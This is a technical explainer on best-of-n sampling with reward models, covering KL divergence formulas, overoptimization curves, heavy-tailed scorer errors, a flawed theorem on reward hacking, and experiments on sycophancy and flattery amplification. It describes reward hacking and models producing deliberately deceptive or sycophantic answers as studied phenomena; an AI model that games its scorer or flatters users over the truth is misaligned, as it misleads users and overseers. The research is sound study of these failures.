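The sampling settings still matter because they determine how much the candidates differ. With greedy decoding, the n answers would be nearly identical, and the scorer would have nothing to choose between. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on training its chat models of that name, reports that a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for one of them when sampling 10 to 100 answers. A temperature that high would be risky for a single answer, but a bad sample does little harm if the scorer rejects it.

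### How far selection moves the answers

Reward model scores have no natural zero or scale, so ranks are easier to work with. An answer's quantile u is the probability that another answer from the same model to the same prompt scores no higher. If u = 0.9, the answer scores at least as high as 90% of the model's answers to that prompt. The quantile of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

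The best of n answers has a quantile below u only if all n of them do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the winner's probability density:

density of the winner at u = n · u^(n−1)

The winner's average quantile is therefore:

∫ u · n · u^(n−1) du = n / (n + 1)

Before selection the density is 1 everywhere, so n · u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection makes an answer at u more or less likely. With n = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, which gives:

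KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Winner's average quantile | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 15% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 47% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | >99.9% | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | >99.9% | 10.0 |

For large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so a little more optimization soon requires a lot more computing. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers takes 60 times as much computing but adds only about 4 nats. The last row shows the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

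The fraction n/(n + 1) is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh answer from the same model. Of the n + 1 answers, each is equally likely to score highest, and n of them are in the group the winner was picked from. This win rate uses the same scorer that chose the winner, so a win rate of 98.5% doesn't mean that people would prefer the answer 98.5% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that if the model and the scorer are both reasonably good, picking the best of a well-chosen n is optimal for achieving a high win rate, in both the data and the computing it needs.

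### When the formula overstates the change

The derivation assumes continuous scores with no ties. Real models have a finite set of likely answers and may produce the same one several times. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers treated it as exact.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n picks the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the Australian example, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.45 nats if the scorer ranks "Canberra" first, but the formula gives 3.17 for n = 64.

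The error is small when every answer is improbable. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. For a Gemma model given prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already clearly too high at around n = 20.

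This mistake is harmless for safety, since best-of-n stays closer to the original model than the formula implies. Published charts that used the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly less efficient than it is.

### How selection amplifies a trait

These calculations apply regardless of why the scorer prefers an answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples of preferences for formatting. In one, both replies consist of the words "Arts & Culture", and the preferred reply is in bold. If a scorer prefers bold text, best-of-n will return more of it.

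Suppose 2% of a model's answers have some trait, and a scorer always ranks those answers above the rest. Best-of-n then returns an answer with the trait whenever at least one of the n candidates has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. At n = 64, 73% of returned answers have the trait. The same formula gives an evaluator's chance of seeing a 2% failure at least once in n samples, but best-of-n also selects the rare answer and shows it to the user.

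Most preferences are weaker than that. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, 10% of answers have the trait, and the trait adds half a standard deviation to the score. If an answer scores s standard deviations above the average for answers without the trait, its odds of having the trait are exp(0.5s − 0.125) times the odds for a random answer. The best of 64 answers typically scores about 2.4, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. They rise from 1:9 to about 1:3, or from a 10% chance to about 25%.

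| n | Trait always preferred, 2% of samples | Trait adds half a standard deviation, 10% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 8% | 15% |
| 16 | 28% | 20% |
| 64 | 73% | 25% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 34% |

A weak preference therefore has a noticeable effect even at n = 4, but the effect grows slowly as n increases. A strict preference for something rare can look harmless in a test with a small n and then determine most of the chosen answers at a large n.

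Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula. If g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, selection changes the trait's share by:

n · Cov(g, u^(n−1))

This follows from the density of the winning answer, which is the original density multiplied by n · u^(n−1). This factor averages 1, so the change in the average of g equals the covariance between g and the factor. If every answer has the trait or none does, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change how common the trait is. Selection can make a trait more common only if the model produces it in some answers and the scorer tends to score those answers higher.

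To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues used questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. They first measured whether a reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected the mistake. Increasing n made the selected answers more sycophantic where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic where correction did.

Average scores can still mislead, because when n is large the selected answer depends mostly on the highest scores. For example, suppose 10% of answers flatter the user, and these score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than the rest but are one and a half times as spread out. Best-of-2 returns flattery about 9% of the time, slightly less often than ordinary sampling. Best-of-64 returns it more than a fifth of the time, because the wider spread puts some flattering answers near the top of the whole distribution.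 A developer who compared only the averages would expect selection to reduce flattery.

### A complete example with five answers

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a model with only five possible answers, so the exact probability that each one wins is easy to calculate. Best-of-n returns a given answer with probability Fⁿ − F′ⁿ, where F is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than the given one, and F′ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

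| Answer | True quality | Score | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 30% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| c | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16% | 55% | 7% | 0% |
| d | 0.4 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 24% | 65% | 0.7% |
| e | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 99.3% |

The scorer correctly ranks a, b and c, which make up 96% of ordinary samples. It overrates only d and e. At n = 8, selection mostly returns c, the best answer. At n = 64 it mostly returns d, and at n = 1,000 it almost always returns e, which is nearly worthless. Real scorers can fail in the same way. On the school mathematics problems in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), accuracy peaked and then fell while the score kept rising.

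Checking the scorer on ordinary samples would probably not reveal the problem with e, because a test of 100 random answers has a 61% chance of not including e. Wahi makes the general point that the errors selection finds are often too rare to show up when developers validate the scorer.

The example also shows the limit on the KL divergence. Returning e every time would give a divergence of ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats. At n = 60,000 the true value is therefore 5.3 nats, but the formula gives 10.0.

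### What "rejection sampling" can mean

Many papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that best-of-n can differ from the method statisticians call rejection sampling. The name also covers two rules that accept or reject answers one at a time, so readers have to check which procedure a paper uses.

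One rule, which Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat", draws answers until one reaches a fixed score threshold. If a random answer reaches the threshold with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average. The accepted answer has a win rate of 1 − w/2 against a new random answer, and the KL divergence is ln(1/w).

| Rule | Average draws | Win rate by the scorer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
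| Best-of-64 | 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| Accept the top 1.6% (1 in 64) | 64 | 99.2% | 4.16 |
| Accept the top 4.2% | 24 | 97.9% | 3.17 |

The threshold rule gives higher scores than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but lower scores for the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues find the same trade-off and conclude that the threshold rule is better for raising the score with a fixed amount of compute.

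The threshold's main drawback is that the number of draws is unpredictable. Even when 1 in 64 answers qualifies, 37% of requests take more than 64 draws. The same threshold may accept half the answers to an easy prompt and almost none to a hard one, so a practical system needs a maximum number of attempts. Best-of-n always stops after n draws, but it returns the best candidate even if all of them are bad.

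The statistical method instead draws exact samples from a chosen target distribution. The usual target multiplies the model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The parameter β is the degree of caution. A large β leaves the model's distribution almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. The software draws an answer and accepts it with probability:

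exp((r − r_max) / β)

Here r is the answer's score and r_max is the highest score any answer could get. With β = 1, the software always accepts an answer with the maximum score, accepts one that scores a point lower 37% of the time, and accepts one that scores three points lower 5% of the time. The software samples answers from the model's own distribution, so the accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly.

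Exact sampling can take many draws. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the best possible answer scores four points above the mean. With β = 1, the software accepts about one draw in 33. With β = 0.5, it accepts about one in 410, and the accepted answers average 1.9 points above the mean, with a KL divergence of 1.9 nats. Best-of-17 has the same KL divergence, and its answers average 1.8 points above the mean. Exact sampling gives the highest average score possible for its KL divergence, but here it uses about 24 times as many draws as best-of-17 to gain a tenth or two of a point.

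Nobody knows r_max for a real model either, so *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the highest score among 64 sampled answers and kept eight of the 64, which makes the method approximate. Newer samplers, such as those in *Uniform Race* (2026) and the soft versions of best-of-n, also approximate the target with a fixed number of draws.

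### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same kind of scorer to change the model's weights. The training objective is typically the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal solution is the exp(reward/β) distribution from the previous section, so in principle exact rejection sampling and reinforcement learning produce the same distribution of answers.

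Best-of-n differs from this ideal because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose a bug gives one strange answer a score of 1,000 when all others score between −3 and 3. Under exp(reward/β) with β = 1, that answer would take nearly all the probability, even if it was very rare to begin with. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. If the strange answer comes up once in a million samples, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million.

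Selection can only return answers that the model samples. As Wahi notes, a language model without cut-offs gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so few answers are strictly impossible. But an answer with a probability of one in a trillion is too rare to find with any practical n. Training can make such an answer common by reinforcing small steps towards it, because each update changes what the model samples next.

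Gao and colleagues saw this difference in their experiments, where KL divergence grew roughly with the logarithm of n for best-of-n and roughly with the square of the number of training steps for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion answers per prompt to reach 20 nats, by the formula. However, reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence for the same improvement, and some of the changes it makes to a model are unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly the two methods optimize.

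The same flaw in a scorer can affect answers whether the scorer is used to select them or to train the model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edited a reward model to make it less sensitive to superficial traits such as length and confidence. They used the original and edited versions to select answers from two small models and to train those models. In both uses, the edited version reduced unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the quality of the answers to be about the same.

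Selection is easier to undo than training because it leaves the weights unchanged. A developer who discovers a flaw in the scorer can replace it or set n to 1, and the next answer won't have the problem. But each request takes n times as much compute to generate. Some companies accept a similar increase in compute for their most expensive products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that "Pro" tiers of chat models often use related techniques.

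### Training on the selected answers

A developer can avoid paying for n answers on every request by training the model to produce the winners directly. This is often called rejection sampling fine-tuning, which adds yet another meaning to the term. The textbook describes it as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, typically 10 to 30 or more per prompt.
2. A reward model scores them all.
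3. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answers.
4. The developer trains the model to imitate them, with the same method used for human-written examples.

The rule for choosing which answers to train on affects what the model learns. In the textbook's example, a model writes four answers to each of five prompts. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives five examples, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. If a reward model gives low scores to all answers on some topic, perhaps because the right response is a refusal, keeping the best answers overall could remove that topic from the training data.

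The textbook also recommends training a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers. If this copy does as well as the one trained on the answers the reward model picked, the reward model contributed nothing useful.

Meta used this method alone for the first versions of the Llama 2 chat model and added reinforcement learning in later ones. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidates. According to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Meta then trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers. A scorer's preferences can therefore spread to models whose answers it never scored.

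The effect of best-of-n multiplies when a model is trained on the winning answers and the process is repeated. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* describes experiments with a repeated cycle of collecting 2,048 best-of-32 winners, training the model on them, and starting again with the new model. If the model learned to reproduce the winners' distribution perfectly, picking the best of 32 answers from the trained model would be equivalent to picking the best of 32 × 32, or 1,024, from the original.

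| Rounds of training | Equivalent selection from the original model | KL divergence (nats) | Always-preferred trait, originally 2% | Top-scoring answer, originally one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | Best-of-32 | 2.5 | 48% | 0.003% |
| 2 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.9 | >99.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | Best-of-32,768 | 9.4 | >99.9% | 3.2% |

These numbers are for a single answer from the trained model, with no scorer running. After two rounds, a trait that the original model showed in one answer out of 50 appears in nearly all answers. Removing the scorer no longer helps, because the preference is now in the weights. The developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

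Real training is less exact than this. A round with 2,048 winners from best-of-32 involves about 65,500 candidates, so there is only a 6% chance that a one-in-a-million answer appears among them. The prediction in the last column is therefore much less likely to hold in practice than the one for the common trait. Training can also go further than imitation, since a model that learns to flatter users on the training prompts may also flatter them on prompts where the scorer would have preferred a correction.

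## How true quality rises and then falls as n grows

Wahi chose the numbers in the five-answer example so that selection mostly returns the best answer at n = 8 and a nearly worthless one at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with trained reward models.

To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a gold reward model:

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
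2. The gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scored both answers in each pair and marked the higher-scoring one as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. For each n, they selected answers by the proxy score and recorded the gold score of the winners.

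As n grew, the winners' proxy scores kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and later fell. The following formula fits the average gold score, measured from its level at n = 1:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict their results up to n = 60,000 well. Predicting new results is much stronger evidence for the formula than fitting data they had already seen.

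The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers per prompt to reach.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
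| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The curve is broad at the top. A developer who stops at n = 16 still gets 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the compute needed to reach the peak, and one who goes past the peak to n = 1,000 loses only 5% of the possible gain.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked a confused passage about mussels at n = 1 (gold score −0.52), "A sponge" at n = 10 (0.48), a tornado at n = 100 (−0.34) and a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55).

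The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the riddle's usual answer, the sponge. A gold reward model makes errors too, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment can't capture any gap between the gold labels and what people want. Real overoptimization could begin earlier than it does in their curves.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxy grew. In the example above, halving β to 0.125 would double the height of the peak and move it from 4 nats (n = 147) to 16 nats (n = 24 million). With a good enough proxy, true quality would start to fall only at an n too large to use in practice.

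More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

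This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, ln M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Because the first two fits are so close, the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the formula holds beyond the tested range, improving the peak again by as much as it improved from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

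Their explanation starts with a simplified world in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the scorer has no information about the rest. At best, it can therefore find the best answer among those 2M. The best of m draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, which gives the slow growth. The full limit also includes the KL divergence:

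gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence exceeds the second term, more selection can't raise the limit. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with ln n, so there is little reason to increase n faster than in proportion to M.

The size of the model that writes the answers mattered less. When Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

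Reinforcement learning produced a different curve:

R = d(α − β ln d)

The α and β here are separate values fitted to the training runs, and the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it eventually reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n. Penalizing KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

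### Luck in the scores

As with step-by-step search, random errors in the scores don't by themselves explain why quality falls. Suppose each answer's score s is its true quality X plus a random error Z, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero. The average quality of answers with score s is then:

E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and scoring error have equal variance, then on average half of a high score is luck. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. For a million answers, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. Quality keeps rising as n grows, although the score overstates it by a widening margin.

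Selection on noise therefore explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues also saw the gold score fall, so they concluded that either the errors were less well behaved than assumed or something else was going wrong.

### Errors with heavy tails

The scorer may occasionally make enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution can determine whether strong selection works.

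One analysis considers a rule that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, and assumes that errors in the score are independent of quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the accepted answers back to that of a random answer. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases that average without bound.

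A small example shows why. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The scorer adds an independent random error. The chance that an answer is good, given its score, depends on how the errors are distributed:

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
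| 10 | >99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace errors have a scale of 1, and the t errors have three degrees of freedom. A bad answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a good one needs an error of 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is over 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times less likely, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence that an answer is good. Under the t distribution, which has a heavy tail, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9, and at a score of 100 the two errors needed are almost equally likely.

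As n grows, the winner comes from further down the table. With normal errors, the winner is increasingly likely to be good. With Laplace errors, that probability levels off, and with t errors it rises and then falls back toward 50%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same three outcomes occur more generally when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it.

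In simulations up to n = 512, true quality always showed a clear fall when the errors followed a t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still heavy, but true quality did not fall because its return to average is so slow that the fall would begin only at a larger n.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found little sign of them. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from a small Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for texts with very high scores, but the highest-scoring ones were so improbable that using one for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

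These tests measured the scores rather than the errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. Even so, the tests make it unlikely that independent heavy-tailed errors explain what Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained on answers where longer is always better. It learns to reward length, which works until selection finds answers much longer than any in the training data. Beyond that length, extra words no longer improve quality, but the score keeps rising. The scorer then makes its largest errors on particular kinds of bad answer. Gao and colleagues think failures like this, outside the range of the training data, are the main reason their gold scores fell.

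Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the fall as a race between right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow bell curves, the best of n answers scores about μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Right answers usually have the higher average, which matters most when n is small. But if wrong answers have more widely spread scores, their best score grows faster and eventually catches up, at about:

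n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

Suppose a reward model's scores for right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The formula gives n* = 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.2, n* would be about 268,000. Because n* is so sensitive to small differences in spread, two similar reward models could have very different safe limits on n. The formula is only a rough guide, because it overstates the highest scores when n is small and doesn't locate the exact peak in accuracy.

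With the standard deviation of 1.4 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an answer that scores 2 is right 70% of the time. This falls to 48% at a score of 4 and 22% at a score of 5. The errors all follow bell curves, so accuracy can fall without a heavy tail.

Independent heavy-tailed errors eventually make selection useless, but errors that vary most for bad answers can make it harmful. Gui and colleagues prove that if normally distributed errors vary most at one particular level of quality, the selected answer's quality approaches that level as n grows, even if that level is the worst possible. In one of their simulations, quality fell by 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a random answer. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem, since a scorer in one of the failing simulations ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

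### How many times the curve can turn

A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) would rule out true quality rising again once it has started to fall as n grows. If quality is falling at n = 100, for example, it would not start rising again by n = 1,000.

Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy score. The winner's density is n · u^(n−1), so the average true reward under best-of-n is:

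f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

According to the theorem, f either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, for any true reward that is bounded. Khalaf and colleagues then use the slope of r at its two ends to distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | r at the lowest scores | r at the highest scores | Predicted effect of raising n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Quality always rises |
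| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Quality always falls |

The theorem is false in this general form. A counterexample is:

r(u) = 1.0825u − 1.9223u² + u³

This function is bounded and never negative between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1.08 at the bottom and 0.24 at the top, so the table predicts monotonic improvement. The average of u^k among winners is n/(n + k), which gives:

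f(n) = 1.0825 · n/(n + 1) − 1.9223 · n/(n + 2) + n/(n + 3)

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1505 |
| 2 | 0.1605 |
| 5 | 0.1540 |
| 10 | 0.1514 |
| 100 | 0.1580 |
| Limit | 0.1602 |

The true reward rises, falls and rises again. Stopping at the first peak happens to be right here, since n = 2 gives the highest reward. But if the first coefficient were 1.0925, the reward would be 0.1672 at n = 2 and would approach 0.1702 as n grows. A developer who stopped at the first decline would then miss the better results, which begin at about n = 72.

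The proof has a subtle mistake. The slope of f is an average of r(u) × (1/n + ln u), and for any fixed n this product changes sign only once as u goes from 0 to 1. Khalaf and colleagues then apply a classical result that limits how often such an average can change sign as n varies. But that result requires the function being averaged to stay the same as n varies, and this product contains n.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that works. They look at the gain from one more sample:

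f(n + 1) − f(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) · r′(u) du

A new answer changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the first n answers all fall below quantile u and the next one lands above it. The slope r′(u) doesn't depend on n, so the classical result applies, and f can't change direction more often than r does. If r rises and then falls, true quality under best-of-n has at most one peak. The cubic changes direction twice, at u = 0.42 and u = 0.86, so it doesn't meet this condition.

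Even when r changes direction only once, the slopes at its ends can suggest the wrong regime. For r(u) = 0.5 + u − 1.5u², the average true reward drops immediately, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 2, although the slopes of 1 at the bottom and −2 at the top match the table's entry for a rise and then a fall. The slope at the bottom describes only the lowest-scoring answers, which best-of-n rarely returns.

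A better test uses both the change in true quality from n = 1 to n = 2 and the slope of r at the highest scores. If r changes direction at most once, they determine the regime. For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues show that going from n = 1 to n = 2 improves true quality exactly when the scorer prefers a random right answer to a random wrong one more than half the time.

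Whether real reward models meet the condition has to be tested. Some of the small, 44-million-parameter proxies that Khalaf and colleagues trained produced the familiar single peak. But a benchmark score averages over many prompts, and the average of several curves that each change direction once can change direction more than once.

### Curves from recent reward models

On tasks with checkable answers, selecting answers with published reward models usually helps, at least for moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were right at least as often as answers overall. The six exceptions were all in Python programming.

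Only one combination of reward model and task had a clear rise and fall. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on the programming task peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Three other reward models made the programs worse from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so using a large reward model isn't enough to prevent the decline. Gui and colleagues didn't establish why programming was the exception.

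They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two math benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward model saw both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly fall as n grew. With a Skywork model based on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the harder benchmark was still rising at n = 256.

When a Tulu 3 reward model was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. With the question masked but the usual conversation format kept, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The unfamiliar format therefore probably caused much of the larger drop.

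Yano and colleagues tested much larger values of n. They generated 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and scored them with six reward models that ranked highly on a 2025 benchmark. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. In their theory, this combination makes accuracy fall as n grows. In the tests, accuracy kept rising in some cases, leveled off in some and fell in others. Falls were especially common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

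A flaw that affects only the highest scores doesn't show up until n is large enough to reach them. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw limited to the top fraction δ of answers can change accuracy by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a flaw in the top 1 in 10,000, this limit is 0.3 percentage points at n = 32, 2.5 at n = 256, and 63 at n = 10,000. A curve that rises all the way to n = 256 is therefore poor evidence that a much larger n is safe.

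## What preference models select: agreement, truth and refusal

A gold score combines everything that makes an answer good, so it can rise with n while one quality, such as truthfulness, gets worse. Finding out whether selection makes answers more sycophantic therefore requires measuring sycophancy itself. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in two experiments in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In both, the clearest effect of selection was to reduce sycophancy. The paper also shows that a preference model sometimes scores a flattering falsehood above the truth, which is easy to misread as evidence that best-of-n increases sycophancy.

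### Two experiments with the Claude 2 preference model

In the first experiment, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The preference model used to train Claude 2 then picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 32. The prompts tested three kinds of sycophancy:

- **Answer:** the user tentatively suggests an answer to a factual question.
- **Mimicry:** the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. A reply that repeats the mistake without correcting it counts as sycophantic.
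- **Feedback:** the user asks for comments on an argument and says whether they like it.

Selection reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, although the researchers call the overall effect mixed. They then added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for honest answers that ignore the user's own mistakes and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the preference model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. Its weights were unchanged, so it could already recognize truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

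A scorer that sometimes prefers sycophantic answers can still reduce sycophancy. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and the scorer prefers the sycophantic answer in 45% of mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Best-of-2 draws two sycophantic answers 25% of the time and a mixed pair 50% of the time, so it returns a sycophantic answer 25% + 0.45 × 50% = 47.5% of the time. That is slightly less than the original 50%, but far more than the 25% that a perfect scorer would leave.

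The second experiment, which was much harder for the scorer, used 266 misconceptions sorted into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 was to call them true. The researchers told the helpful-only model to deceive the user with subtle, persuasive arguments for each misconception, and drew 4,096 answers. They compared the ordinary preference model, the version prompted to value truth, and an ideal scorer that picks a truthful answer whenever there is one. An answer counted as truthful if Claude 2 judged that it clearly refuted the misconception.

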